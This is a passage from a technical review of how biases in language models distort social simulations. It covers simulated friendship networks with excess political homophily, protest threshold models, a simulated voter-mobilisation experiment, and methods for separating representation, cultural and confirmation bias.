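Only Gemma showed a large effect of repetition that was strongest for ratings of truth. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that Gemma may be the most realistic of the four models for simulating misinformation, but they didn't test people on the same feeds. The agents could also comment on or reshare the repeated statement, and their reactions stayed in the prompt, so some of the effect may come from agents staying consistent with what they had already written. The other posts in the feed accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statement did.

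Repetition can raise an agent's belief in a claim whether or not the claim fits what the agent already thinks, unlike confirmation bias. The two are easy to confuse in a simulated rumour. An agent surrounded by believers hears the rumour often, and may accept it because it is familiar rather than because it fits the agent's existing beliefs.

### Which bias explains which result

| Result | Most likely explanation | Main doubt |
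|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 agents drift towards accepted facts | Model prior | Good arguments may have persuaded some of them |
| Agents told to be biased keep disagreeing | Confirmation bias supplied by the researchers | Nobody matched its strength to real people |
| Partisans become moderate even among allies | Model prior | Too little confirmation bias could add to it |
| Uncommitted Claude Opus 5 agents converge with or without discussion | Model prior | The model may just prefer moderate answers |
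| Committed Claude Opus 5 agents leave their side only after discussion | Too little confirmation bias, or sycophancy | About half of the movement occurs without discussion |
| GPT-4.1 agents listen to peers who think like them | Confirmation bias in the search for evidence | Real people may do this just as much |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B agents agree on false claims | Agreement bias | Larger models that do the same need another explanation |
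| Simulated people share only what they believe | An exaggerated link between belief and behaviour, outside the three biases | Averaging over models may inflate it |
| Repetition raises belief in some models | Familiarity, outside the three biases | Agents may be repeating their own earlier reactions |

The table omits representation bias and cultural bias because none of these experiments isolates them. The Republican agents' large concessions could come from representation bias, if the model knew too little about Republicans, or from an equal pull on every persona, as in the example of the student and the farmer. To show representation bias, a researcher would have to compare two groups that start equally far from the model prior, one common in the training text and one rare, and find that the rare group drifts more. To test for cultural bias, a researcher could compare populations from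 different countries and check whether their opinions converge on one country's norms.

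## Effects on simulated social networks and political mobilisation

When simulated people choose their own friends, the model's errors shape the network through which rumours and arguments later spread. A political movement adds a step, because people must also act on their beliefs, and many will do so only after seeing others act.

### Measuring who befriends whom

Researchers can measure homophily by comparing the ties in a network with the ties that would form if people ignored group membership:

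homophily ratio = (observed share of ties that cross groups) / (share expected by chance)

A ratio of 1 means no sorting, and a ratio of 0 means that nobody has a friend in another group.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat are Democrats, and Dan, Eve and Fay are Republicans. Their friendships form a chain: Ann–Ben, Ben–Cat, Cat–Dan, Dan–Eve and Eve–Fay. One of the five friendships crosses party lines, a share of 0.2. Nine of the 15 possible pairs cross party lines, so the expected share would be 0.6 if friendships formed at random. The ratio of the actual share to the expected share is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33, so cross-party friendships are 67% less common than they would be by chance.

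Some studies instead report a same-group ratio, which is the observed share of same-group ties divided by the expected share. Here four in five ties join members of the same party, and the expected share is six pairs in 15, so the ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2. The highest possible ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5. This maximum depends on group sizes, so ratios for different traits are hard to compare.

### Too few friends across party lines

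The main study of friendships chosen by language models comes from Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*. They drew 50 personas from US population statistics, each with a gender, age, race or ethnicity, religion and party. They tested six models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, and generated 30 networks with each of three prompting methods:

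- in the global method, the model lists every friendship in the group at once;
- in the local method, it plays one persona at a time and picks friends from a list of the others;
- in the sequential method, it also sees the friendships formed so far.

Chang and colleagues compared the generated networks with eight real friendship networks, from groups such as physicians, students and prisoners. The global method produced too few ties and too little clustering, meaning that a person's friends were too rarely friends with each other. The local and sequential methods came much closer to the real networks. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched them best, so the main figures are for that model.

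Party affected the simulated choice of friends more than any other trait. Cross-party ties were 82% rarer than chance with the local method and 66% rarer with the sequential one. In a 2016 study of Twitter by Yosh Halberstam and Brian Knight, they were 47% rarer than chance. In a large group split evenly between two parties, about 9, 17 and 26 of every 100 ties, respectively, would cross party lines.

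The comparison with Twitter favours the simulations, because Halberstam and Knight studied people who followed politicians, and these people may prefer like-minded contacts more than most users do. People's offline contacts are even less politically divided than those on Twitter. The isolation index is the average share of conservatives among conservatives' contacts, minus the same share among liberals' contacts.

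| Contacts | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| Voluntary associations | 0.145 |
| Work | 0.168 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.187 |
| Family | 0.243 |
| People you trust | 0.303 |
| People you discuss politics with | 0.394 |
| Twitter | 0.403 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, sequential method | 0.530 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, local method | 0.729 |

The other five models sorted people by party even more strongly. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, no tie crossed party lines, and the network split in two. A rumour that started among the Democrats in such a network could not reach a Republican, whatever the agents thought of it.

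Chang and colleagues tested whether party mattered only because it goes along with other traits. If most of the Democrats were also young and unreligious, a model that matched people by age and religion would seem to match them by party. The researchers shuffled the traits among the personas, which kept the size of each group but broke the links between traits. Party remained by far the strongest influence. It was also the strongest when the model saw only one trait at a time, although sorting then increased on every trait. Short personas may therefore produce more divided societies than detailed ones.

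Adding detail to personas helps only if the detail is free of politics. When Chang and colleagues had the model invent interests for each persona, 62.5% of Democrats liked "social justice", compared with 0.2% of Republicans, and 41.6% of Republicans liked "conservative politics", compared with no Democrats. Networks built from the interests alone were less sorted, but party still divided them more than any other trait.

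Chang and colleagues suggest that the models overestimate political sorting partly because their training text comes from a polarised internet where people often discuss that polarisation. They did not test this explanation. Testing it would require models trained on text with different amounts of such discussion.

### Realistic networks with the wrong neighbours

The eight real networks had no information about party, so Chang and colleagues had to check structure against one set of people and politics against another. Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, narrowed this gap by building personas from 100 real respondents to an American National Election Studies survey. The survey had asked how many of each person's friends or family were Democrats and how many were Republicans, on a scale from 1 ("none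 of them") to 5 ("all of them"). These answers made it possible to detect when a simulated network was wrong about the party mix around a particular person, even if it looked right as a whole.

Tonin and colleagues generated 1,000 social networks by having five models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families choose friends for each persona. They varied the number of candidates in each request, the order of the traits and the randomness of the output, and ran every combination ten times. They called a network plausible if five measures, including clustering and the average number of friends, fell within the range found in 57 real networks. By this test, 332 of the networks were plausible. The share was 2% when the model judged one candidate at a time and 80% when it chose from lists of 50.

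Plausible simulated networks did not necessarily match the survey on the party of people's contacts. The two Llama models and the larger Qwen model gave partisans too many contacts in their own party and too few in the other. With Llama-3.1 70B, the errors exceeded one point on the five-point scale. Mistral 7B and the smaller Qwen model instead gave nearly everyone, including Republicans, too few Republican contacts. The one-at-a-time format almost never produced a plausible network, but for several models it came closer to the survey on this measure, so choosing the format with the most plausible networks could easily have made the partisan mix of contacts less accurate.

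Two networks can have almost the same overall level of political sorting but place the same persona in different surroundings. Tonin and colleagues compared pairs of networks from the same model that were closely matched on sorting by vote. Some personas' surroundings differed by about a full point on the scale, even among plausible networks.

The errors also varied by group. All five models underestimated how many Democrats were around Hispanic respondents and people with a degree, and four of the five did so for African Americans. Larger models were no more accurate than smaller ones. Representation bias would produce uneven accuracy like this, but the study did not measure how much training text there was for each group, so it can't show that a shortage of text was the cause.

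Part of the excess separation may come from the way Tonin and colleagues converted friendships into survey answers. They divided the range from 0% to 100% into five equal bands, so a Democrat with 15% Republican friends is counted as answering "none of them", and one with 85% Democratic friends as answering "all of them". Real people would probably choose a less extreme answer in both cases. The survey also counted relatives, whom people don't choose for their politics, while the models chose only friends. Neither problem easily explains why two of the models gave Republicans too few Republican friends.

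### Which bias produces the extra sorting

Excess political homophily in a simulated network could come from stereotypes of partisans, a default assumption of an American context, or a general preference for like-minded people. Each cause would count as a different one of the three biases, or fall outside them.

An American default is the easiest explanation to rule out for these two studies, because the personas were Americans and the simulated networks were more divided than real American ones.

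The default could still distort simulations of other countries. Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*. They used three sizes of GPT-4.1 to generate 192 networks set in the United States, India, Japan or Brazil. Political sorting changed more with the setting than sorting on any other trait did, so the models did not simply repeat one American pattern. But every network used the same 50 personas, 26 Republicans and 24 Democrats, drawn from US statistics. Japan has no population of Republicans and Democrats to compare them with. A proper test would need Japanese personas with Japanese parties, and data on real friendships between those parties' supporters.

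Kilaru and colleagues also kept the setting American and changed the language of the prompt. In English, Spanish, Hindi and Japanese, the same-party ratio stayed between 1.57 and 1.79. With this roster, that makes cross-party ties between 55% and 76% rarer than chance, which is still more division than on Twitter. A group of Americans should have the same friends whatever language the researcher writes in, so this stability needs no special explanation, though Kilaru and colleagues suggest that political ties are so prominent in mostly English training text that they survive translation. More surprisingly, prompting in Hindi sharply increased sorting by religion, to a same-group ratio of 1.74 with the global method, although the people and the country had not changed. The assumptions about what matters in a friendship seem to have changed with the language.

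Party usually had the highest ratio of any trait in three of the four prompting methods, while age usually did in the global method. Some of that difference may come from the measure. With two parties of nearly equal size, the same-party ratio cannot exceed about 2.04, whereas the ratio for traits with more and smaller groups can go higher. But the ratio for party was lower with the global method than with the others, and the ratio for age was higher, so the request did change which traits the model used.

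A preference for like-minded friends would resemble confirmation bias in the search for evidence, because people who befriend only their own side hear only its arguments. GPT-4.1 agents in the electric-car debate did ignore peers whose opinions were far from their own when they could choose whom to hear. But if this preference explained these friendships, the models should overestimate sorting on every trait that reflects a person's outlook, including religion. Chang and colleagues found signs that the models instead underestimate sorting by religion and by race.

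Stereotyped portrayal is the best remaining explanation. The models give party more weight than any other fact about an American, both when they invent hobbies and when they pick friends. When Chang and colleagues prompted for reasons, 86.7% of the reasons mentioned party and 43.0% mentioned religion, the next most common, although a model's account of its own choices is weak evidence. This stereotyping doesn't fit the definition of representation bias as a scarcity of text, because text about Democrats and Republicans is plentiful. It resembles the exaggerated links between race and musical taste. Post-training may contribute, as it seemed to in Grief-Albert and colleagues' survey experiment, but Tonin and colleagues tested only post-trained models.

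### How lost variety can stop a protest

Flattening threatens simulations of collective action more than most, because a protest depends on the people who are least like the average. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does. Somebody with a threshold of 0 will protest alone, while somebody with a threshold of 50 waits for a crowd. At each step,

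number taking part next = number of people whose threshold is no higher than the number taking part now

and the protest stops growing when the two numbers are equal.

In a group of 100 people, each person will join a protest once a certain number of others have joined, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and so on until all 100 have joined. The average threshold is 49.5. If a model gives everybody that average, nobody will go first, so there is no protest.

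| Thresholds of the 100 people | Average threshold | Number who join |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| The same, except that the person who needed 1 now needs 2 | 49.51 | 1 |
| The same, with every threshold moved 41% of the way to the average | 49.5 | 0 |
| All 49.5 | 49.5 | 0 |

The third row keeps 59% of the real spread, the same share that Llama 3.1 70B kept in Ziaei's survey test after supervised fine-tuning. The lowest threshold is then about 20, so 21 protesters would have to arrive from outside before any of the 100 joined, whereas the original group needed none. Checking the average threshold would not reveal a problem in either population.

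Too little variety among simulated people can also make a simulated protest too large. Suppose 50 residents would join at once, and the other 50 would join only a crowd of at least 150. If 80 outsiders turn up, the crowd stops growing at 130. If every resident instead had the average threshold of 75, all 100 would join, and the crowd would reach 180. Designers therefore can't correct for flattening by assuming that simulated movements are always too small.

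The second row of the table, taken from Granovetter, shows how much can depend on one person. Real crowds may be less sensitive to such small changes, since Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome more stable. In the second group, for instance, one of the two people who need two companions might join on impulse after seeing only one, which would restart the protest. Language-model agents may also lack this randomness. Designers sometimes set the model to give its most likely answer every time, and post-trained models often repeat themselves even when the settings allow variation.

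Asking the model to supply the variety may not work. When Jang and colleagues asked a post-trained model for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. If a designer used those answers as thresholds, about 78 people in 100 would wait for 42 others to join the protest. The remaining 22 would be too few to reach that number, whatever their thresholds, so the 78 would never join. An ordinary random-number generator avoids the problem, but the thresholds are then the designer's assumption rather than the model's output.

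*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* argues that a simulation doesn't have to get every individual right, because agents following very crude rules can still produce realistic group behaviour, but that its agents often need to differ from each other as much as people do. For a protest, the most important differences are among people with low thresholds, who will join when few others have, and few validation studies examine these differences. Nobody seems to have compared the thresholds of language-model agents with those of real people, so the size of the error is unknown.

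Excess homophily can also stop a movement. In the chain of six friends, suppose Ann starts a petition and everybody else signs once one friend has signed. The petition passes from Cat to Dan, who support different parties, and all six sign. Without that friendship, as in the networks from GPT-4o, only three sign. For a movement that belongs to one party, the same error could instead help it spread, because supporters would see an unrealistically large share of their friends taking part.

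### Voter mobilisation on a simulated platform

Voting offers a better test than protest because it has been studied in a very large experiment on real people. In 2012, Robert Bond and colleagues reported an experiment on 61 million Facebook users. On election day, some users saw a message encouraging them to vote, and others saw the same message with the faces of friends who had said they had voted. The message with friends' faces raised turnout, while the message alone had no detectable effect.

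Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, rebuilt this experiment in October 2025 with about 20,000 agents. They combined profiles from US census data with a real network of Twitter followers. The profiles and the Twitter accounts came from different people, so the researchers matched them at random and then let each agent revise whom it followed. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave every agent a political stance that included a voting habit, such as "rarely votes".

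In each round, the active agents read up to five posts, chose which to like or reply to, and rated their likelihood of voting from 0 to 4. Agents in the informational condition saw a banner above the rating question that began "VOTE OR BE SILENCED!" Those in the social condition also saw how many users were likely to vote and the names of up to six accounts they followed that planned to vote. On election day, each agent reported whether it had voted (1) or not (0).

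Shirani and Bayati ran the whole design five times. They found the total effect of a message by comparing a run in which every agent saw it with a run in which none did. They estimated its direct effect by introducing it gradually and comparing agents who had seen it with agents in the same run who had not. The total effect minus the direct effect is the indirect effect, which passes from one agent to another.

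| Outcome | Simulation | Facebook experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of exposure | Up to 30 rounds | One day |
| Informational message | +1.2 percentage points in total | No detectable effect |
| Social message, direct effect | +3.9 points | +0.39 points |
| Social message, indirect effect for each unit of direct effect | 0.4 | 4.7 |

The simulation ranked the messages correctly, with a total effect of 5.6 points for the social message. But the direct effect was ten times too large, and influence between agents was far too weak relative to it. On Facebook, most of the extra votes came from people whose friends had seen the message. Anyone who used the simulation to plan a campaign would spend too much on showing the message to everybody and too little on reaching people with many close friends.

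Shirani and Bayati offer several reasons for the gap. Their agents saw the message for weeks, had no distractions and never met offline, where much of the influence between friends happens. They add that other field experiments, which contacted voters in different ways, raised turnout by 1% to 10%. Long exposure can't fully explain the gap, because the social message had already raised voting intentions by about 1.5 percentage points in the early rounds.

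Suggestibility is another possible cause. Post-trained models tend to follow cues in a prompt, and the banner stood directly above the question about voting. Other agents' posts, some of which also urged people to vote, came earlier in the prompt and were mixed with posts on other subjects. This arrangement could produce a large direct effect and a small indirect one. The study did not include a run with an equally prominent banner about something irrelevant, which would help to test this explanation.

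Two of the design choices also built in results that might be mistaken for findings. The election-day prompt included each agent's last stated likelihood and instructed the agent to take it into account, so the close match between intentions and votes is little evidence that the model captures how people follow through on their plans. Shirani and Bayati also gave the full GPT-4.1 to better-educated agents in demanding jobs, and the smaller mini and nano versions to others, to imitate differences in political sophistication. Any difference in turnout between graduates and other people could therefore come from the difference in models. Kilaru and colleagues found that the nano version chose noticeably different friends from the two larger ones, and a Czech study shows that its predictions about voting are even stranger.

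### Online movements and elections abroad

Studies that compare simulated movements with real ones are rare. *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (Mou, Wei and Huang, 2024) simulated Twitter users during three movements that began in the United States: MeToo, the protests over the end of the constitutional right to abortion, and Black Lives Matter. Each simulation included 1,000 people who had tweeted about the movement. GPT-3.5 played the 300 most influential or active users, and older equation-based models governed the other 700. The opinions of the 300 fed into these equations, but the 700 had no influence on the 300.

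The 300 agents took the same position as the real users in 90% to 97% of cases, but high agreement was easy to reach because nearly all the real users either supported the movement or were neutral. Mou and colleagues also report an F1 score, which falls when a model misses the rarer positions. If 97% of real posts were supportive, agents that always voiced support would be right 97% of the time but have an F1 score of about 0.33, assuming the three positions are weighted equally. The MeToo agents scored 0.34. The agents struggled to write anything unsupportive, which Mou and colleagues think made the simulated public too favourable overall.

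Mou and colleagues simulated each of the three movements using five sets of equations, with and without GPT-3.5 agents. Adding the agents brought the rise and fall of average opinion closer to the real pattern in all 15 comparisons, but made the level of opinion less accurate in eight. The better timing is hard to interpret because the events took place between 2017 and 2022, and GPT-3.5's training data may have included accounts of how they unfolded. The study also can't show whether a model can predict what leads a bystander to join, because everyone in the sample had already tweeted about the movement.

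A simulation can also predict the right election winner while leaving out the people who would organise against that winner. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026), the model predicted votes in nine states in the 2024 US presidential election, and with one type of persona it got the winner right in eight. In California, 98.2% of its personas voted Democratic and none voted Republican, although millions of real Californians did. A protest by Californian Republicans could not start in that simulated population, whatever rules the simulation used to decide who joins a protest.

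The evidence from outside the United States is limited. In the available studies, researchers ask simulated people one at a time whether and how they voted, so the simulated people never persuade or recruit one another. None of the studies compares a simulated protest with a real one.

In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026), four OpenAI models played 3,880 Czech survey respondents in the 2021 parliamentary election. The models worked in Czech from ten traits per respondent, such as age, region, income and interest in politics. For each person, the model gave a probability of voting and a probability of choosing each party. The researchers multiplied the two, so a person with a 50% chance of voting counted half as much as someone certain to vote.

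The best models came within about 2.5 percentage points of the parties' real shares on average, similar to good pre-election polls. Memorised election results could account for some of this accuracy. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the result without using personas, its average error was 0.5 points. The personas did add some information that the result alone lacks. For example, parties that shared voters in real life also drew support from similar simulated people.

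The models disagreed on turnout. GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of the respondents no chance of voting, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave none of them a zero chance. The accuracy figures measure the parties' vote shares, so a model could score fairly well even if most of its simulated electorate did not vote.

In *United in Diversity?*, Von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024) found an error in the other direction when they used GPT to predict the votes of real survey participants across the European Union in the 2024 European Parliament elections. According to LMU Munich's summary, *Is human public opinion really “United in Diversity” in LLMs?* (2024), the model overestimated turnout in Germany and underestimated support for the far right, and its predictions changed with the language of the prompt. The low estimate of far-right support might come from a lack of text by far-right voters, from socially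 approved answers or from a foreign picture of German politics, but the summary doesn't include the evidence needed to tell which.

Errors in simulated turnout affect how many people a campaign can still persuade to vote. If a model gives most citizens almost no chance of voting, even a good message may appear useless. The same message has few people left to mobilise if the model predicts that nearly everybody will vote anyway. Two designers could therefore test the same campaign on the same personas and reach opposite conclusions because they used different models.

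## How a designer can tell the biases apart

A wrong result rarely shows which bias caused it. Suppose simulated farmers come to support a subsidy cut that real farmers reject. The model may have learned from too little text by farmers, it may apply another country's attitudes to farming, or its agents may change their minds too easily. A designer can learn more by changing one part of the simulation at a time and checking how the error changes. The table lists the result expected from each bias in seven such tests. "No firm prediction" means the bias is compatible with either result.

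| Test | Representation bias | Cultural bias | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-interaction baseline | Error appears in silence and is larger for groups with little text | Error appears in silence and leans towards one culture | Error appears only once agents receive or choose messages |
| Negated statements | The opinion is wrong in the same way under both wordings | The same | The same |
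| Change of prompt language | Accuracy changes if the group writes mostly in the other language | With no country named, answers may shift towards the norms of that language's speakers | Agents favour agreeable evidence about as much as before |
| Swapped or shuffled persona traits | Naming a thinly documented group changes the answers too little or in the wrong way | Changing the country leaves the answers close to the default culture's | Changing only the assigned opinion reverses which evidence the agent accepts |
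| Base against post-trained model | The same groups fare badly in both | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |
| A different developer's model | The same groups fare badly, because developers use similar web text | The lean remains if it comes from shared text, and may change if it comes from post-training | No firm prediction |
| Balanced evidence shown to both sides | Agents start from the wrong opinions but weigh the evidence evenly | Agents on both sides drift towards the default culture's view | Agents on each side give more weight to the evidence that supports them |

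### How the tests work and how they mislead

A baseline without interaction separates errors in what agents believe from errors in how they respond to each other, as it did in Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' debate about electric cars. An error that appears only in discussion can come from sycophancy, poor portrayal or the wrong amount of confirmation bias. For example, an agent might state a farmer's opinion correctly but lose the debate because it defends that opinion with arguments no farmer would use.

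Pairing a statement with its negated version detects agreement bias, which can be mistaken for any of the three biases, but it can't separate the three from each other. The test gives a false alarm when the two versions aren't true opposites. For example, someone who likes pizza and sushi equally should disagree that pizza is better and agree that it isn't, but both answers suggest a preference for sushi.

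Changing the prompt language is most useful when the prompt names no country, because the language is then one of the few clues to whose norms apply. The answers could also shift because the translation changed the question or because the model follows instructions less well in the new language. As a control, the designer can have the model play people from an unrelated country in both languages. If their answers also shift, the language itself is probably the cause.

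Swapping a trait in the prompt shows whether the model uses it. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) tests this by comparing the real answers of one education group with the model's answers when the prompt names a different group. If the model uses the label, its error should be smallest when the prompt names the right group and should grow as the named group becomes less similar. Llama-2-7B showed this pattern only after fine-tuning on survey data, and then even for education groups that were missing from the training data. Shuffling traits among the personas, as Chang and colleagues did, also breaks the links between traits.

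A persona's layout can affect the answers as much as its content. This is the main finding of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). In the study, pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. Every persona described a strategic player who wanted the highest payoff. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents had a cooperation rate 76 percentage points lower when this description was written as a bullet list instead of a paragraph.

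A third layout, a table, had an equally drastic effect against an opponent that always cooperated. Agents given the table earned 2.00 points per round more than agents given a paragraph. Against such an opponent, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so 2 points is the largest possible difference. The table therefore led agents to defect in practically every round, while the paragraph led them to cooperate.

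Before attributing a change in behaviour to a swapped trait, a designer should therefore measure how much the answers change when only the layout changes. Ye and colleagues recommend labelling a finding "implementation-sensitive" if it depends on a choice like layout. If a result depends on a real social condition, such as how often like-minded people are connected, they don't apply that label, and the designer should limit the claim to the conditions in which it holds.

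Layout can also mislead a comparison between developers. The change that moved GPT-5.2 by 76 points moved Claude Haiku 4.5 by about 77, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 36 and DeepSeek-V3.2 by 1. Two models could therefore appear to portray people differently when they differ only in how they respond to bullet points. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their developers train them on much of the same web text.

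A developer's home country doesn't reliably predict a model's default culture. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked models from the United States, Poland and China how important God is in people's lives. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, had a larger error for Chinese personas (0.436 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for American (0.348) or Slovak (0.286) ones. It was also by far the smallest of the three models, so its poor result may have little to do with where Alibaba built it.

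Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows at which stage of training an error arises, but not which bias it is. Flattening, for instance, can look like ignorance of a group even when it arises mainly in post-training, as in Ziaei's experiment. The comparison can also mislead if the base model doesn't stay in character, because its answers are then partly noise.

### Why balanced evidence needs agents on both sides

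Showing agents balanced evidence is the most direct test for confirmation bias, but it works only if the agents start on both sides of the issue. Suppose opinions run from −2 to +2, and each agent hears one message that is either 1.5 points above its opinion or 1.5 points below it. An agent with confirmation bias moves 40% of the way towards a message from its own side and 10% of the way towards one from the other side. An agent without confirmation bias moves 25% of the way towards every message, but the model prior also pushes it up by 0.225 each time. If both agents start at +0.5, each moves up 0.6 after the higher message and down 0.15 after the lower one, so the test can't distinguish them. If both start at −0.5, the agent without confirmation bias moves by the same amounts as before, but the agent with it moves up 0.15 after the higher message and down 0.6 after the lower one.

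| Agent | Shift after the higher message | Shift after the lower message |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias, starting at +0.5 | +0.60 | −0.15 |
| Confirmation bias, starting at −0.5 | +0.15 | −0.60 |
| Pull of the model prior, starting at +0.5 | +0.60 | −0.15 |
| Pull of the model prior, starting at −0.5 | +0.60 | −0.15 |

Confirmation bias and the model prior predict identical results for agents that start at +0.5. The predictions differ only for agents that start at −0.5, because confirmation bias changes direction with the agent's side while the model prior doesn't. A designer who tests only climate sceptics, for example, could easily mistake one for the other.

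The messages on the two sides must also be equally strong, because a fair-minded agent will move further towards the side with better evidence. Human raters can check the strength of the messages beforehand.

### Splitting an opinion shift into its causes

The tests so far change one thing at a time. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, instead fitted an equation that estimates several influences at once. Two agents discuss a statement, and the equation predicts how far one agent's opinion will shift in the next round. It adds up four influences:

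interaction = α_k × e^(−t/τ) × (x_j − x_i)

topic bias = β_topic,k × e^(−t/τ) × (±b_k − x_i)

agreement bias = β_agree,k × e^(−t/τ) × (2 − x_i)

anchoring = β_anchor,k × e^(−t/τ) × δ × (x_1(0) − x_i)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x_i and x_j | The current opinions of the agent and its partner, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) |
| k | The topic |
| t | The number of rounds so far, from 0 to 4 |
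| α_k and the three β_k | The strength of each influence on that topic |
| b_k | The opinion towards which the model drifts on that topic, with a plus sign for the original statement and a minus sign for its negation |
| δ | 1 for the agent that speaks second, 0 for the agent that speaks first |
| x_1(0) | The first speaker's opening opinion |
| τ | How long an influence lasts: after τ rounds it has 37% of its original strength. Each influence has its own τ |

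Each influence pulls the agent's opinion towards a different point. Interaction pulls it towards the partner's opinion, topic bias towards the model's usual view, agreement bias towards "strongly agree", and anchoring towards the first opinion in the discussion. Topic bias is close to what earlier sections called the pull of the model prior.

Actual shifts vary around the predicted shift. The equation sets their standard deviation at ε × H + σ_k, where H measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the five possible answers, ε is the effect of that spread on the standard deviation, and σ_k is the topic's remaining noise. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a broad range of plausible values for every unknown and uses the data to narrow it.

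A designer can use the equation to separate agreement bias from the other effects, as an invented example shows. An agent with an opinion of −1 talks to a partner with an opinion of +1, and the model's usual opinion is +1.5. The strengths are 0.2 for interaction, 0.3 for topic bias and 0.1 for agreement bias, with no anchoring. If the designer negates the statement, all three opinions change sign.

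| Influence in the first round | Original statement | Negated statement |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.2 × (1 + 1) = +0.40 | 0.2 × (−1 − 1) = −0.40 |
| Topic bias | 0.3 × (1.5 + 1) = +0.75 | 0.3 × (−1.5 − 1) = −0.75 |
| Agreement bias | 0.1 × (2 + 1) = +0.30 | 0.1 × (2 − 1) = +0.10 |
| Total shift | +1.45 | −1.05 |

Interaction and topic bias cancel when we add the two totals, which leaves 0.40. This sum is four times the strength of the agreement bias, wherever the agent starts. To separate interaction from topic bias, the designer can change the partner's opinion. Moving the partner from +1 to 0 would reduce interaction on the original statement to +0.20 and leave the other influences the same.

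Brockers and colleagues applied the equation to six models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mixtral, DolphinMixtral (a version of Mixtral with its alignment training undone), GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. The 12 topics ranged from vaccination and abortion to free will and whether Bach was a greater composer than Stravinsky. To give an agent an opinion, the researchers had the model write a short monologue from that point of view and used it as the agent's persona. They ran 25 discussions for every combination of starting opinions. After each of the five rounds, they asked both agents about the original and the negated statement, then removed the questions from the agents' memory.

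The agents moved mostly in the first round or two. In all six models, topic bias on its own explained more of the movement than any other single influence. Agreement bias varied far more between models. It was about as strong as topic bias and interaction in Llama, close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, and negative in Qwen, whose agents tended to disagree. Interaction tended to be the strongest influence in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, partly because their agents hardly moved and so showed little bias.

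Anchoring was negative in every model except DolphinMixtral, so second speakers seemed to move away from the first opinion they heard. But the equation would also give a negative value if second speakers simply gave way less than first speakers, because in the first round the opening opinion is also the partner's current opinion. Anchoring predicted very little by itself, so it doesn't much matter which explanation is right.

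Brockers and colleagues tested their method on artificial discussions generated with known strengths, which the equation recovered. This shows that the method works if real discussions follow the equation, but not that they do. The researchers acknowledge that different mechanisms can produce similar paths. They studied only pairs of agents, did not compare them with human discussions, and sometimes failed to give an agent its assigned opinion. For example, when told to strongly disagree that vaccination is necessary, Llama began one monologue with a disclaimer and defended vaccines. That agent started at +1.99 instead of −2.

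### A term for confirmation bias

The equation has no term for confirmation bias, because an agent gives the same weight to a partner on its own side as to one on the other side. One way to add it is to replace the interaction term with

interaction = α_k × (1 + c × s) × e^(−t/τ) × (x_j − x_i)

where s is +1 if the partner is on the agent's side of zero and −1 if not. When c is 0, the agent is even-handed. With α_k = 0.25 and c = 0.6, the weights are 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 for allies and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 for opponents, as in the biased agents above. A c of 1 would mean that the agent ignores opponents completely.

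Without this term, the equation would probably make a biased agent look like one that mostly ignores everyone, especially if most of its partners were opponents. Brockers and colleagues suggest a different extension, in which agents ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. That would not capture confirmation bias, because under this rule an agent at +0.5 would listen to a mild opponent at −0.5 and might ignore a radical ally at +2, whereas a biased agent would favour the ally.

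Estimating c requires agents on both sides of an issue to meet both allies and opponents. The published discussions already include these pairings, so other researchers could fit the extra term without running new simulations. The fit might not be informative, however, because many of the agents quickly left the side they were supposed to be on.

### Recovering an agent's hidden anchor

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, June 2026) estimated a pull of this kind separately for each agent. Groups of three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. In each of five rounds, every agent saw one neighbour's previous answer and revised its own probabilities. In one run, confidence in the correct diagnosis, Covid-19, rose from 0.60 to 0.93. That was higher than any agent's starting confidence, which can't happen if agents only average each other's opinions.

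Pokharel and Dantu therefore gave each agent a hidden anchor, an opinion that keeps pulling it whatever its neighbour thinks:

shift = α × (neighbour's opinion − own opinion) + β × (anchor − own opinion)

If γ stands for β × anchor, the equation becomes

shift = α × (neighbour's opinion − own opinion) − β × own opinion + γ

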